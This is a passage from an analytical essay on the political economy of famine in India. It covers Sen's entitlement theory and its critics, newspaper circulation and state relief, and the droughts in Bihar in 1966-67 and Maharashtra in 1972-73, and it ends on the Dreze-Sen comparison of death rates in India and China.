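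The legal model also has trouble accounting for grain that the state took. The colonial government removed rice from coastal districts to keep it from the Japanese, and in December 1942 it forcibly requisitioned stocks from mills and warehouses in and around Calcutta. A government that seizes grain under its own orders is not legally looting, but the effect on people who needed to buy that grain may be the same.

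Osmani answers Rangasami by comparing famine to a race. We define the winner as the runner who reaches the tape first, but we explain the victory by looking at the whole race and the training before it. Similarly, the entitlement approach defines famine by its last stage, but analysts can still study the decades before. Utsa Patnaik had done so for Bengal, where she found that food per head fell by 30 percent between the wars. She agreed with Sen that wartime inflation set off the famine, but thought the long decline explained why it killed so many. Osmani concedes that Sen's own case studies contain little history. His defence accounts for slow impoverishment, which changes what people own and what they can get for it. It answers Keen's objection less well, because a raid or blockade depends on the aims of people who are not at risk of hunger.

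### A framework or a theory?

Osmani's wider defence is that most critics have mistaken the kind of claim Sen was making. Sen rejected only the approach of studying every famine by looking at total food per person. The hypothesis that a harvest failure caused a particular famine may still be true. If a crop fails and its growers starve, they have suffered an entitlement failure, so the model includes food shortage as one possible cause. The model is for finding out which people lost access to food and how, which a national total cannot show.

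Bowbrick regards this as an evasion. He compares the approach with a theory that famines happen whenever the "Famine Fairy" waves her wand, which no evidence could refute. He is right that nobody can test the statement that entitlement failure causes famine, because it is true by definition. But evidence could have refuted Sen's prediction about labourers and sharecroppers, and it probably has refuted his claim about Bengal's food supply. Bowbrick overstates his case when he says that nobody has contested his refutation, because Osmani cites replies by Sen from 1986 and 1987.

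Without Bengal, Sen would still have less evidence for what was new in his theory. British officials in nineteenth-century India already knew that a bad harvest starved people by putting them out of work. One of them, Baird Smith, described India's famines in 1862 as "rather famines of work than food". According to Osmani, Sen's advance was to see that a famine can begin without any fall in food production. If the harvest of 1942 was as bad as Sen's critics think, those officials would have understood the Bengal famine, and the evidence for Sen's new idea has to come from other cases, such as Bangladesh in 1974.

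### The claim about democracy without Sen's figures

Sen's claim about democracy can hold even if food is scarce where people are starving, but it requires that the government have the means to prevent famine. A shortage would undermine the claim only if it were too large for any government to cover. Osmani reports that Bowbrick's 1986 paper distinguished shortages that better distribution could relieve from those so severe that even perfect distribution could not. Bengal on its own may have faced the severe kind, but it was part of a country with a cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons. The minister's figure for the shortfall, 2.4 million tons, was about 4 percent of that crop, and the merchant's figure, 1 million tons, was less than 2 percent.

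Under a plan drawn up in Delhi in late 1942, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India over the following year, but the authorities delivered only 44,000 tons in the first seven months. In July 1943 the opposition in Bengal's provincial assembly demanded that the government declare a famine area. But the assembly had no power over British shipping, and in September the war cabinet refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Ó Gráda argues that those in authority knew of the shortfall and that the famine was "the product of wartime priorities". Sen's point about incentives fits Ó Gráda's account at least as well as it fits Sen's own, since the ministers who set those priorities did not need Bengali votes.

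## How do newspapers and elections make a government respond?

After independence, elected state governments ran relief in India. Unlike the war cabinet of 1943, their ministers needed the votes of the people they governed. But elections do not automatically help the hungry, since poor people often know little about what politicians do and are less inclined to vote than richer people. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) modelled when politicians would benefit from helping the poor, then tested their predictions on Indian states.

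### An incumbent who wants to be re-elected

The model has two periods with an election in between. A fraction γ of citizens, less than half, are vulnerable to disasters. In the first period, a disaster strikes a fraction β of the vulnerable, who become needy. The incumbent can put effort *e* into helping them, from zero to a maximum *E*. Effort lowers the incumbent's payoff, and Ω is the value of holding office in the same units.

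There are three types of incumbent. Altruistic incumbents always make the maximum effort, selfish ones never make any, and opportunistic ones make an effort only if it improves their chances of re-election. Voters don't know which type they have, but they may find out that the government has helped. Needy voters may see the relief themselves or hear about it from the media, while vulnerable voters who escaped the disaster can learn of it only from the media. A share *p* of needy voters find out, as do a smaller share *q* of other vulnerable voters. Both shares are zero if the incumbent makes no effort. They rise with media activity, *m*, and with effort, though more and more slowly as effort increases. More active media also make each additional unit of effort visible to more people.

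No one in office in the second period faces another election, so only an altruist would help then. Voters who know that the incumbent made an effort can rule out the selfish type. Suppose 20 percent of politicians are altruistic, 50 percent opportunistic and 30 percent selfish. If opportunists make an effort, an incumbent who has helped has a 29 percent chance (20/70) of being an altruist, compared with 20 percent for an unknown challenger. Informed vulnerable voters therefore support the incumbent, and the model assumes that uninformed ones do not vote.

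Everyone else votes on ideology. A share *v* of them supports the incumbent, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and 2*b* − *a*, so its average is *b*. If σ is turnout among vulnerable voters, the incumbent wins when

γσ[β*p* + (1 − β)*q*] + (1 − γ)*v* > ½.

The first term is the votes that relief brings in, and the second is the ideological vote. To win, the incumbent needs the votes of half of all citizens, even though some do not vote. If the incumbent needed only more votes than the challenger, relief would have half as much effect on the chance of winning, but none of the predictions would reverse.

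An opportunist weighs a better chance of keeping office against the cost of effort. If the election is open, the best level of effort satisfies the first-order condition

γσΩ / [2(*b* − *a*)(1 − γ)] × [β*p*<sub>e</sub> + (1 − β)*q*<sub>e</sub>] = 1.

Here *p*<sub>e</sub> and *q*<sub>e</sub> are the rates at which *p* and *q* rise with effort. The second bracket is therefore the additional share of vulnerable voters who find out when effort rises slightly. Multiplying that share by the fraction in front gives the increase in the chance of winning times the value of office. The 1 on the right is the cost of a unit of effort. The incumbent adds effort until the gain from a little more no longer exceeds its cost.

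It follows that an opportunistic incumbent makes more effort when the media are more active, when more vulnerable people vote, and when vulnerable people are a larger share of the population. A larger disaster also increases effort if extra effort is more visible to needy voters than to other vulnerable voters. An incumbent who is certain to win or lose makes no effort.

Besley and Burgess also predict more effort when the incumbent's expected ideological support, *b*, is lower. The algebra supports this only if the ideological vote also becomes more predictable. The condition depends on *b* only through *b* − *a*, which measures how unpredictable that vote is. Lowering *b* with *a* fixed reduces this difference, so the votes gained through relief are more likely to decide the election. If the incumbent's average support fell but stayed equally unpredictable, effort would not change.

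This model formalises the incentive effect but leaves out the information effect, because the incumbent always knows about the disaster. It also differs from Sen's account, in which the pressure comes mainly from people who are not starving. In the model, better-off citizens vote on ideology alone, and relief wins the votes of vulnerable people who may need it next time.

### An illustration: doubling the reach of the media

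Suppose, purely for illustration, that needy and other vulnerable voters are equally likely to find out about relief, and that the share who do is *m*√*e*. That share then rises with effort at the rate *m*/(2√*e*). If *K* stands for γσΩ / [2(*b* − *a*)(1 − γ)], the first-order condition becomes

*Km* / (2√*e*) = 1, and therefore *e* = *K*²*m*² / 4.

Effort is proportional to the square of media reach, *m*, so doubling *m* quadruples effort. The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, vulnerable people are 30 percent of the population, and 70 percent of them would vote. The incumbent can expect between 30 and 90 percent of the ideological vote, and office is worth 2 units of effort, which makes *K* equal to 1.

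| Media reach (*m*) | Effort (*e*) | Vulnerable voters who find out | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 8% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 32% | 47% |

The quadrupling results from the square root. With a fourth root, doubling media reach would multiply effort by only about 2.5. Besley and Burgess's general model implies that effort rises with media activity, but not by how much.

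### Sixteen states, 1958–1992

Indian states are a good place to test the model because they share a constitution and a largely independent press but have very different newspaper readership. Over the period, average daily circulation was 16 copies per thousand people in Orissa, 20 in Bihar, 117 in Maharashtra and 151 in Kerala. Besley and Burgess studied two kinds of relief in sixteen states. Public food distribution, the grain that governments supply through ration shops, rose when food output fell. Calamity relief spending, on things like drinking water, medicine and house repairs, rose when floods damaged crops.

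In simplified form, their regression is

relief = state effect + year effect + δ × need + θ × (need × newspapers) + φ × newspapers + error.

Need is either food output per person, where a lower figure means greater need, or flood damage to crops. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as the long habit of newspaper reading in Kerala. The year effect removes anything that happened to all of India at once. Besley and Burgess also controlled for income, urbanisation, population and transfers from the central government. The coefficient φ shows whether relief is higher in general where more newspapers circulate. The coefficient θ tests responsiveness by showing whether the same loss brings more relief where circulation is higher.

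Indian states with higher newspaper circulation responded more strongly to shocks, through both public food distribution and calamity relief spending. When food output fell by 10 percent, public food distribution rose by 1 percent in states with median newspaper circulation and by 2.28 percent in states at the 75th percentile. Besley and Burgess then replaced actual output with the output predicted from each year's droughts and floods, and the estimated effect of newspaper circulation on the response hardly changed. Richer states did not distribute significantly more relief than poorer ones.

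These increases in public distribution amount to very little grain. Average output was 218 kg per person a year, and average public distribution was about 20 kg. A 10 percent fall in output therefore removes about 22 kg per person, and a 2.28 percent rise in distribution replaces less than half a kilogram of it. Private trade and relief works may replace far more of the lost food, but the distribution figures do not include them. The result is evidence that governments respond more where newspapers have more readers, but it does not show that ration shops alone could have prevented a famine.

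Besley and Burgess's coefficients, applied to the sample averages, imply that 1 percent more newspaper circulation goes with about 0.3 percent more food distribution and 0.7 percent more calamity relief, far less than the 2.4 and 5.5 percent they report. The coefficients also imply that food distribution stops responding to a fall in output when circulation is below about 43 copies per thousand people, and nine of the sixteen states averaged less than that. The estimates are too imprecise to locate this point exactly, but they give little reason to think that food distribution in those states responded much.

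### Which newspapers and which elections?

Besley and Burgess grouped circulation figures for newspapers in nineteen languages into English, Hindi and all others. Only circulation in the third group, mostly regional languages such as Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali, had a statistically significant effect. This fits the model, because regional papers are more likely to report a local flood, and the people at risk are more likely to be able to read them. It also counts against the objection that newspapers are just a sign of general social development, because development should have increased the circulation of English and Hindi papers too.

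Besley and Burgess have good evidence that regional papers matter, but their evidence that Hindi papers do not is weak. Hindi is the main local language in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Haryana, where papers in the "other" group had few readers. Comparing papers by language therefore partly means comparing the Hindi-speaking north with the rest of India. For floods, the estimated effect of Hindi papers on responsiveness was larger than that of regional papers, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

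The evidence on elections is less consistent. States with higher turnout at the previous election spent more on relief for the same amount of flood damage. They also seemed to distribute more food when output fell, but that estimate was not statistically significant. Besley and Burgess measured political competition by the gap in seats between the Congress party, which dominated Indian politics for most of the period, and its main rivals. Closer competition made governments more responsive to falls in food output, and probably to floods. But close competition cannot be essential, because Maharashtra had the least competition of all sixteen states and still got through a severe drought in the early 1970s without a major famine.

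Public food distribution was about 15 percent higher in election years and the years before them. But a fall in output did not raise it by more in those years than in others. State governments apparently used ration shops to please voters before an election whether or not the harvest had failed.

### Newspaper ownership as an instrument

State effects cannot remove an influence that changes over time, such as rising literacy, which increases newspaper sales and may also make voters more demanding. Besley and Burgess did not control for literacy. They tried to deal with the general problem by using an instrument, a variable that changes newspaper circulation but has no other connection with relief. If relief still varies with the part of circulation that the instrument predicts, newspapers are more likely to be the cause.

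Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership as an instrument for circulation. They measured the shares of a state's newspaper titles that belonged to individuals, companies, societies and political parties. People may be less inclined to buy a party's newspaper because they distrust it. Circulation was lower where parties owned more of the titles, and higher where societies and associations did. Using only the circulation that ownership predicted, Besley and Burgess again found that food distribution responded more to falls in output where circulation was higher. The coefficient was about 50% larger than before. They attribute the increase to measurement errors in the circulation figures. The result for floods was similar in size to the earlier one but only marginally significant.

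The main difficulty is that newspaper ownership may affect relief in other ways. A party strong enough to run newspapers may also have local branches that press the government for food or steer it to the party's supporters. Controls for turnout and competition would capture only some of this. Besley and Burgess report that their different ownership measures gave consistent results in a standard statistical test, but the measures would also do so if they all had the same flaw.

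The instrument also predicts circulation rather weakly. Its *F* statistic, the usual measure of strength, was 5.7 for food distribution and 5.9 for calamity relief, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. A weak instrument can make the stated margins of error misleading. The ownership figures also count titles, not copies, so a party newsletter with a few hundred readers counts as much as a large daily.

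Later research gives a further reason to doubt that newspaper markets are independent of politics. *Electoral Importance and the News Market* (Cagé, Cassan and Jensenius, 2023) examines a change in India's electoral boundaries, which an independent commission announced between 2005 and 2007 in most states. After the announcement, circulation rose by a third of a standard deviation in areas that would elect more members of the state assembly. The number of titles rose too, and both increases came, on average, years before the first election under the new boundaries. The effect was strongest for local-language papers, the group that mattered in the earlier study. Cagé and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the short-run increase in circulation to newspaper owners rather than readers' demand, and suggest that owners wanted political influence. If owners behaved the same way before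 1992, some states may have had both more newspapers and more relief because their elections mattered more.

Besley and Burgess's margins of error are also probably too narrow. Circulation and turnout change slowly, so 35 annual observations from one state contain much less information than 35 independent ones. Researchers now usually allow for this by clustering standard errors by state, but Besley and Burgess do not mention doing so. They deposited their data in a public archive at Harvard in 2010, so others can repeat the calculations with a correction.

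### Do voters reward relief?

The model works only if voters reward a government for helping. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, tested this on 21,532 constituency contests in Indian state elections between 1977 and 1999. They measured how far each district's monsoon rainfall was from the best amount for its crops, in standard deviations, a measure of how much rainfall there normally varies from year to year. Each standard deviation away from the best amount reduced the value of the harvest by about 5 percent and the ruling coalition's vote share by 3.25 percentage points.

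State governments raised disaster spending by about 19 percent for each standard deviation by which the weather worsened. This average response won back about 0.52 percentage points of the vote, which Cole and colleagues put at one-seventh of the votes lost to the bad weather. A response twice as large would have offset about a quarter of the loss. Governments therefore lost votes in a drought however well they responded. But ministers' incentive to help depends on how many votes relief adds once the rains have failed. Half a point is a small gain in most contests, though about one in twenty was won by less than one point.

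Cole and colleagues show that punishing a government for the weather can be rational, using a model in which a voter's income depends on the government's ability, the rain and luck. If voters cannot tell how much of their loss was due to the rain, they have some reason to think less of the government. Voters also directed their anger at the people responsible for relief. After bad rains, sitting legislators from the ruling coalition lost 2 to 3 points, while those from the opposition gained about 2.

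The estimated electoral reward for relief may partly reflect competence, since competent governments may spend more on relief and also win votes for other reasons. The result held after controlling for economic growth, budget deficits and the party in power, but none of these measures competence directly. The spending figures also cover whole states, so they do not show whether the money reached the districts where crops had failed. Tarquinio (2020) studied how three Indian states allocated drought relief. She found that the relief increased agricultural production, but also saw signs that governments had sent some of it to the wrong places. If voters can tell when aid goes to the government's friends, better targeting might win more votes than the average estimate suggests.

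### Which relief wins votes?

Timing is a bigger problem for Sen's argument. Cole and colleagues found that voters responded only to rain and relief in the year before an election. Relief given a year earlier won no detectable support. State elections normally come every five years, so most droughts would come too early in a government's term for relief to win votes. Disaster spending rose more steeply with bad rain in election years than in other years, but the difference was not statistically significant.

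Premise 6 requires a government to act before mass death begins, whichever year that is. Voters may forget an ordinary bad monsoon after two years but still remember a famine. The sample cannot rule this out because India had no major famine in the period. Ministers in a parliamentary system can also lose office between elections. Sen's 1982 comparison of India with China relied on this kind of threat rather than a distant election.

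An earlier draft of the same research, *Do Voters Appreciate Responsive Governments?* (2008), suggests that the severity of a disaster also matters. In it, Cole, Healy and Werker compared the worst tenth of monsoons with the next worst tenth. After the worst monsoons, the harvest lost 12 percent of its value and relief spending rose by 57 percent. After the next worst, the harvest lost 8 percent and relief spending rose by 16 percent. A given increase in relief also won about twice as many votes after the worst monsoons. They saw this as an explanation for Sen's observation that democracies handle conspicuous disasters better than quiet deprivation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison is not in the accepted manuscript of the later article and the 16 percent rise was not statistically significant. But it points to a weakness in electoral pressure, since a harvest loss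 of 8 percent can also leave many labourers without work.

Voters may also fail to reward precautions. In a 2009 study of the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2021). Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If Indian voters are similar, a state government that builds up grain stocks and plans relief works in a good year will gain few votes for it, even though those preparations may decide whether relief arrives in time.

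## How did India avert famine in Maharashtra, and what went wrong in Bihar?

State governments in independent India inherited instructions for famine relief, the Famine Codes, from the British. Two droughts show how much depended on whether a government followed them. In Bihar, a poor state in the north-east, relief in 1966–67 came late and relied on American grain. In Maharashtra, the western state around Bombay, the government employed millions of people in 1972–73, and the episode became the standard example of successful famine prevention. Later estimates of the deaths complicate the contrast between the two states.

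### What the Famine Codes required

The Codes go back to a commission that reported in 1880. *Famine Prevention in India* (Dreze 1988) describes its work in detail. Before the commission, officials had often noticed a famine only when starving people wandered into the towns, and the public works they improvised opened too late for many of them. The commission wanted rules ready before the next drought, so it drafted a model code, which each province adapted.

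Local officials had to watch for warning signs such as failed crops, rising prices, unusual migration and sales of assets. When these signs appeared, the government had to declare a famine, which started relief. Relief works had to offer a job to everyone who came forward, at a subsistence wage and a reasonable distance from home. The workers built roads and canals and were paid in cash. People who could not work got free grain or cooked food. The government relied on private traders to bring in supplies, reasoning that they would come once labourers had money to spend.

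Relief works also gave the government a way to identify who needed help. It did not want to support anyone who could manage alone, but its small staff could not investigate millions of applicants. It therefore looked for "self-acting tests", conditions that only needy people would accept. Officials had tried making people travel a long way for relief or live in a poorhouse, but villagers would not leave home until they were dangerously weak. Hard labour for a bare subsistence wage worked better, and officials could control the number of applicants by raising or lowering the wage. However, hungry people had to do heavy work, and an official who set the wage too low could harm them.

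Between 1880 and 1896, officials largely kept local crop failures from turning into famines. Then two enormous famines struck, in 1896–97 and 1899–1900. Dreze gives several reasons why the Famine Codes did not prevent them. Wages on the relief works were so low that workers grew weak and caught epidemic diseases, some of which would have killed people anyway. The government also refused to ban grain exports or import food, although crops had failed across most of the country. Finally, nothing forced officials to apply the Codes, and Bengal's governor did not apply them in 1943.

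Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, links the decline in famines since the 1870s to more effective and generous relief, helped by better transport and a more varied economy. A growing food supply cannot explain the decline, because according to official statistics, food production per head fell by about a third between the mid-1890s and the decade before independence, a period with few large famines outside Bengal in 1943.

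### Bihar, 1966–67

The harvest failed across much of India in both 1965–66 and 1966–67. In Bihar, which had more than 50 million people, grain output in the second year was 48 percent of normal (the 1963–64 harvest), and in Gaya district it was 20 percent. Dreze estimates that the food available per person was about 30 percent below its usual level, even with large deliveries of imported grain.

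Bihar's rules based a famine declaration on the share of people on free relief, the level of prices and the turnout at relief works. Dreze judges that the state met these conditions by late February 1967, when coarse rice cost more than twice as much as in 1965. India held a general election that month. The state government did not declare a famine until 20 April, about two months before the monsoon, which makes large relief works very hard to run.

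Dreze attributes the delay entirely to politics, especially the election and disputes between the state and the central government. Congress lost power in Bihar at that election, so a coalition of its opponents declared the famine. On Sen's account, an approaching election should make rulers act sooner, but the incumbents in Bihar seem to have preferred not to admit to a famine while asking for votes. The election may therefore have prolonged the delay and then, by changing the government, helped to end it.

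Politicians also had to persuade people outside the state. Brass (1986), in *The Political Uses of Crisis*, found that the agencies and governments that eventually sent relief were slow and reluctant to accept that the situation was serious. Local, state and national politicians therefore described it as a "crisis" of unprecedented proportions. Brass argues that such language helped to determine how much relief came, when, and who received it. This is less reassuring than an account in which journalists find hunger and a government responds, because where many people are badly fed every year, somebody has to convince distant officials that this year is different.

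The table shows how late the response was. Its second column reports survey answers about which months had been hard, and the other two show the average number of people on relief.

| Month in 1967 | Answers naming the month as hard | People on relief works | People receiving school meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 368 | 228,000 | 373,000 |
| February | 82 | 318,000 | 1,118,000 |
| March | 14 | 374,000 | 3,269,000 |
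| April | 12 | 432,000 | 3,916,000 |
| May | 90 | 607,000 | 4,282,000 |
| June | 151 | 692,000 | 4,054,000 |

People surveyed named November and December 1966 as the worst months almost as often as January. For most of them, the worst months were over by the time the government declared a famine in April. Dreze takes this timing as evidence that relief worked and that it should have started earlier. The evidence that relief worked is weaker, because hardship fell sharply between January and February, before most of the school meals had begun.

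The meals departed from the Codes. CARE, an American charity, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, ran the programme with the government, mainly for children and for pregnant and nursing women. Relief works were supposed to be the core of the response, but they employed a share of the population only about an eighth as large as Maharashtra's did in the same months of 1973. Some people may have preferred a free meal to hard labour, but Dreze thinks it at least as likely that Bihar failed to provide work to everyone who wanted it.

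Most of the imported grain was American food aid. Many more people would have gone hungry without it, but relief shipped from the United States was slow and could easily be interrupted. The closure of the Suez Canal in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war and political bargaining over aid both threatened the supply.

The central government had meanwhile banned private grain trade between zones of the country, officially to make it easier to buy grain in surplus states, presumably for transfer to those that were short. In practice, the ban kept traders from taking grain to Bihar, where rice in August 1967 cost more than four times as much as in Haryana in the north-west. Dreze concludes that India could have moved much more food to Bihar from its own better-supplied states.

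### Did Bihar have a famine?

In May 1967, with relief well under way, farm labourers in the worst areas of Bihar were eating about 1,210 calories a day, and cultivators about 1,840. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) uses these and similar figures to argue that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own definitions, since food consumption had collapsed suddenly and some classes suffered far more than others. He regards it as a counterexample to the claim that democracy and a free press prevent famines.

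The calorie figures clearly show that people in Bihar were severely hungry. But if a famine is a surge of deaths, calorie figures can't establish whether there was one, and the death records conflict. Registered deaths give a death rate about a third higher in 1967 than in 1968. A separate scheme that recorded births and deaths in sample areas shows no noticeable rise. A national household survey suggests that Bihar's death rate went from below the Indian average to about 20 percent above it.

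Myhrvold-Hanssen relies mainly on registered deaths. The demographer Tim Dyson considers Bihar's annual death rates "virtually useless" because officials abruptly changed how they calculated them. In *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia* (1993), he prefers the infant mortality rates, which avoid this problem but also miss many deaths. These rates show no real sign of a rise for the state as a whole in 1966 or 1967. Dyson concludes that there is little evidence of major excess mortality, but that the data are too poor to rule it out.

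A state average can also hide a local disaster. By Dyson's measure, infant mortality rose most in the districts with the worst harvests and was below its trend in some others. In Palamau, Hazaribagh and Gaya, three of the worst-hit districts, the registered rate roughly doubled. Bihar may therefore have had a famine in a few districts that was too small to show in the statistics for 50 million people.

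The official count of starvation deaths doesn't reliably show how many people starved. Across India, governments acknowledged 2,353 allegations, nearly half of them in Bihar. They admitted 217 at one point but later reclassified these as suicides by "voluntary starvation". Dreze thinks disputes over such allegations still often pushed governments to act, even when officials denied everything. The Codes made officials responsible for preventing starvation, so a single named victim gave journalists and opposition politicians a specific failure to complain about.

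### Maharashtra, 1970–73

Maharashtra also had more than 50 million people, and its rains failed three years running. Its 1972–73 cereal harvest was about 50 kg per person, and the total was less than half that of 1967–68. The government responded with relief works that hired everyone who applied and paid them in cash. At the peak, the works employed 5 million people, around a tenth of the state's population.

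Their wages were useful only if there was food to buy. The central government had again banned private grain trade between states and promised to supply the shortfall through some 30,000 ration shops. The official plan was 12 kg of grain per person a month, but most people got 4 kg or less. On paper, Maharashtra should have starved. Dreze adds up the grain that officials recorded in 1973, in millions of tonnes:

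2.67 (harvest after seed and waste) + 2.40 (sold through ration shops) − 0.24 (bought up by the government) = 4.83.

This is 91 kg per person for the year in a population of 53 million. Yet the National Sample Survey, a large official household survey, found that people ate about 140 kg of cereals each. The total gap is more than 2.5 million tonnes.

Dreze concludes that traders smuggled in the missing grain. The survey usually gives higher figures than the supply statistics, but even if it was 20 percent too high, more than a million tonnes remain unexplained. People had not left the state in large numbers, and after three droughts there could have been little grain in store. The relief works had put money into the villages, prices had risen well above those in neighbouring states, and officials who were either realistic or corrupt let the lorries through. Public wages thus drew in private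 grain, as the Famine Codes intended, partly because the government failed to enforce its own ban.

People still ate less than in normal years, but Dreze found that different classes shared the shortfall fairly evenly. Few families had to sell land, although many lost livestock. Doctors' surveys of young children in the worst-hit areas also suggest a milder crisis than Bihar's. In Bihar in 1967, 38 percent of the children examined had no visible sign of a nutritional deficiency, and 16 percent had marasmus, a form of severe wasting. In Maharashtra the figures were 69 percent and 2 percent. The samples were small, and the comparison probably understates malnutrition in Maharashtra because the children examined there came from families already on the relief works.

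The writer Om Prakash Deepak visited stone-breaking relief works in March 1973 and reported crushed hands and eyes injured by splinters (Deepak 1974, *1972-73*). Pay depended on the amount of work done, with a daily maximum but no minimum. He put average earnings at 1 to 1.50 rupees a day. Coarse grain cost about 2 rupees a kilogram outside the ration shops, so a day's pay bought half to three quarters of a kilogram. Deepak was sure that people were dying and that local registers blamed age or illness. He also complained that governments had abolished famine by calling it "scarcity".

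### The deaths of 1973

Dreze thought mortality in Maharashtra had risen "little if at all". In the official sample figures he preferred, the rural death rate fell from 14.5 per thousand in 1972 to 13.1 in 1973. Another official publication gave 15.6 for 1973, which would mean the rate rose, but it included a warning to treat that figure with caution.

Dyson and Maharatna compared the deaths registered during the drought with the number expected from the trend in other years, and estimated about 130,000 excess deaths. Most occurred between July and November 1973, just after the monsoon had returned. In the great Indian famines of the late nineteenth century, deaths also peaked about a year after food prices rose, when rain brought malaria to people who were weak and had lost some of their immunity during the dry months. Deepak had worried about the same season because farmers who went back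 to their fields would have to give up their relief wages long before they had a crop to eat.

Dyson found that, within Maharashtra, death rates rose most in the districts with relatively good harvests and fell in some of those with the worst. This fits Dreze's view that relief reached the places that needed it. Differences in rainfall may also explain part of the pattern, and so may migration, if hungry people moved to the districts with better harvests and died there. Dyson warns against interpreting the death figures on their own.

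The estimate of 130,000 excess deaths matters for Sen's claim because a dataset that counts any episode with at least 100,000 as a famine has to include Maharashtra in 1973, even though the government was running one of the largest relief programmes in the world at the time. The death rate was about 2.5 per thousand people, compared with roughly 35 per thousand in Bengal in 1943–44 on the consensus estimate. It seems more accurate to say that Maharashtra prevented most of a famine than that it had none. The usual ranking of the two states is also less secure than Dreze's account implies. Bihar had worse relief and worse hunger, but the better evidence of excess deaths comes from Maharashtra, partly because it kept better records.

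### Why did a secure government act?

Maharashtra had the weakest party competition of any state Besley and Burgess studied. Their model would therefore predict a less responsive government there than in Bihar, where the ruling party was about to lose an election.

One explanation is that so many people needed help. A government might safely neglect hunger that affects few voters, but in Maharashtra a three-year drought had driven farmers as well as landless labourers onto the relief works. Congress depended on rural votes, and a party can lose that many supporters even when its rivals are weak. Influential people also had their own reasons to keep the works open. Landowners wanted the roads and irrigation tanks that the works produced, and according to Deepak, village headmen and their relatives often supervised the work gangs and handed out the pay.

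Pressure also came from outside electoral politics. Labourers on the works marched and went on strike over pay and conditions. During the drought, the press reported how little grain the ration shops were supplying. Newspapers had far more readers in Maharashtra than in Bihar, but comparing two states cannot show that readership made the difference, since Maharashtra was also richer and better administered.

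Habit may also have mattered. By the 1980s many states no longer consulted their relief manuals, and Dreze suggests this was partly because the rules had become routine. He describes responding to a threatened famine as increasingly a "political compulsion" after independence, which is close to what Alex de Waal calls an anti-famine political contract. Such an expectation could lead a government to act even when it had little to fear from the next election, but it would not explain why Bihar, under the same constitution, had responded so slowly six years before the crisis in Maharashtra.

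### From relief works to a right to employment

The Famine Codes promised work only after officials had declared a famine, and in Bihar relief stalled at that step. Maharashtra removed the step by guaranteeing employment, an idea that V. S. Page, who chaired the upper house of the state legislature, had promoted since the 1960s. The drought works put the idea into practice, and the legislature made it law in 1977. Rural adults could then demand unskilled manual work from the state in any year, whether or not the government acknowledged a crisis.

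India followed with a nationwide guarantee, the National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005, later named after Mahatma Gandhi. It entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year and to an unemployment allowance if the authorities did not provide work within fifteen days of an application. In Sen's terms, the law increased what a labourer could legally obtain with his endowment. When landowners stop hiring, he still has a claim to a wage, which he can make months before anyone would call conditions in his district a famine. A rise in applications from the people at risk also gives the authorities an early warning.

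A legal claim does little to help people if the money runs out or wages arrive months late, and both were common complaints about the scheme. In December 2025 Parliament passed a law to replace the 2005 act. It guarantees 125 days of work, but the central government sets each state's allocation in advance, and states must cover any spending above it. Most states must also pay 40 percent of the cost, whereas the central government used to pay all the wages for unskilled work. The law also provides for work to pause for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labour.

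These terms would matter most in a drought, when demand for work rises and a state's own revenue is likely to fall. A state that had used up its allocation would have a reason to turn applicants away unless the centre gave it more. Officials would then regain the choice of whether to provide work, which Maharashtra's law had taken from them, and would make it based on the budget.

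## Why does India prevent famine but tolerate chronic undernutrition?

Drought relief in India has been uneven, but it has kept failed harvests from becoming famines on the scale of 1943. It does little for people who are underfed every year, whatever the harvest. In his 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, Sen wrote that Indian life expectancy had risen from 33 to 52 years since independence, but that China and Sri Lanka had achieved much more. Dreze and Sen later quantified the contrast with China.

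### India's ordinary deaths and China's famine deaths

Dreze and Sen started from the crude death rate, the number of deaths in a year per thousand people. In the mid-1980s it was about 12 in India and 7 in China. India had 781 million people in 1986, so the difference came to

(12 − 7) / 1,000 × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million deaths a year.

The highest estimate they used for the Chinese famine of 1958–61 was 29.5 million deaths. Dividing that by India's 3.9 million extra deaths a year gives 7.6 years. They concluded that every eight years or so, more people died in India because of its higher normal death rate than had died in China's famine. The interval would be six years if the famine killed 23 million people and eleven if it killed 43 million, the highest figure Ó Gráda reports.

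Hunger did not cause all of these 3.9 million deaths. Dreze and Sen attributed China's advantage to public health care as well as to food distribution. In 1981 China had one doctor for every 1,730 people and India had one for every 3,700. The figure is therefore an estimate of India's deaths from deprivation in general, and it does not measure how many were due to chronic undernutrition.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2010), attacked the comparison after admirers of Mao used it to excuse the famine. He argued that letting strangers die of poverty is not morally equivalent to murder, and that Mao's government forced peasants into communes at gunpoint and then seized much of their food. This is a good reason to judge the Chinese government more harshly, but it does not change the number of Indian deaths. Dreze and Sen did not offer that number to excuse Mao.

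Caplan also thought it absurd to claim that China had no deaths from malnutrition in normal years, and he doubted the official statistics. Dreze and Sen's calculation does not assume this, because it uses only the difference between the two countries' death rates, but it does depend on the accuracy of China's rate. If the true rate was 9 per thousand instead of 7, India's annual excess deaths fall to 2.3 million and the interval grows to nearly thirteen years. Dreze and Sen also had doubts about China's official rate, which rose from 6.2 in 1979 to 7.1 in 1983. They thought that better recording of deaths might explain part of the increase, which would mean that the earlier figures were too low.

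Caplan's last objection was that India was itself socialist, and that its economic policies had held back growth that would have saved millions of lives. If so, elected governments kept those policies for decades with little political penalty for the deaths. That would strengthen the case that elections put little pressure on rulers to prevent slow harm.

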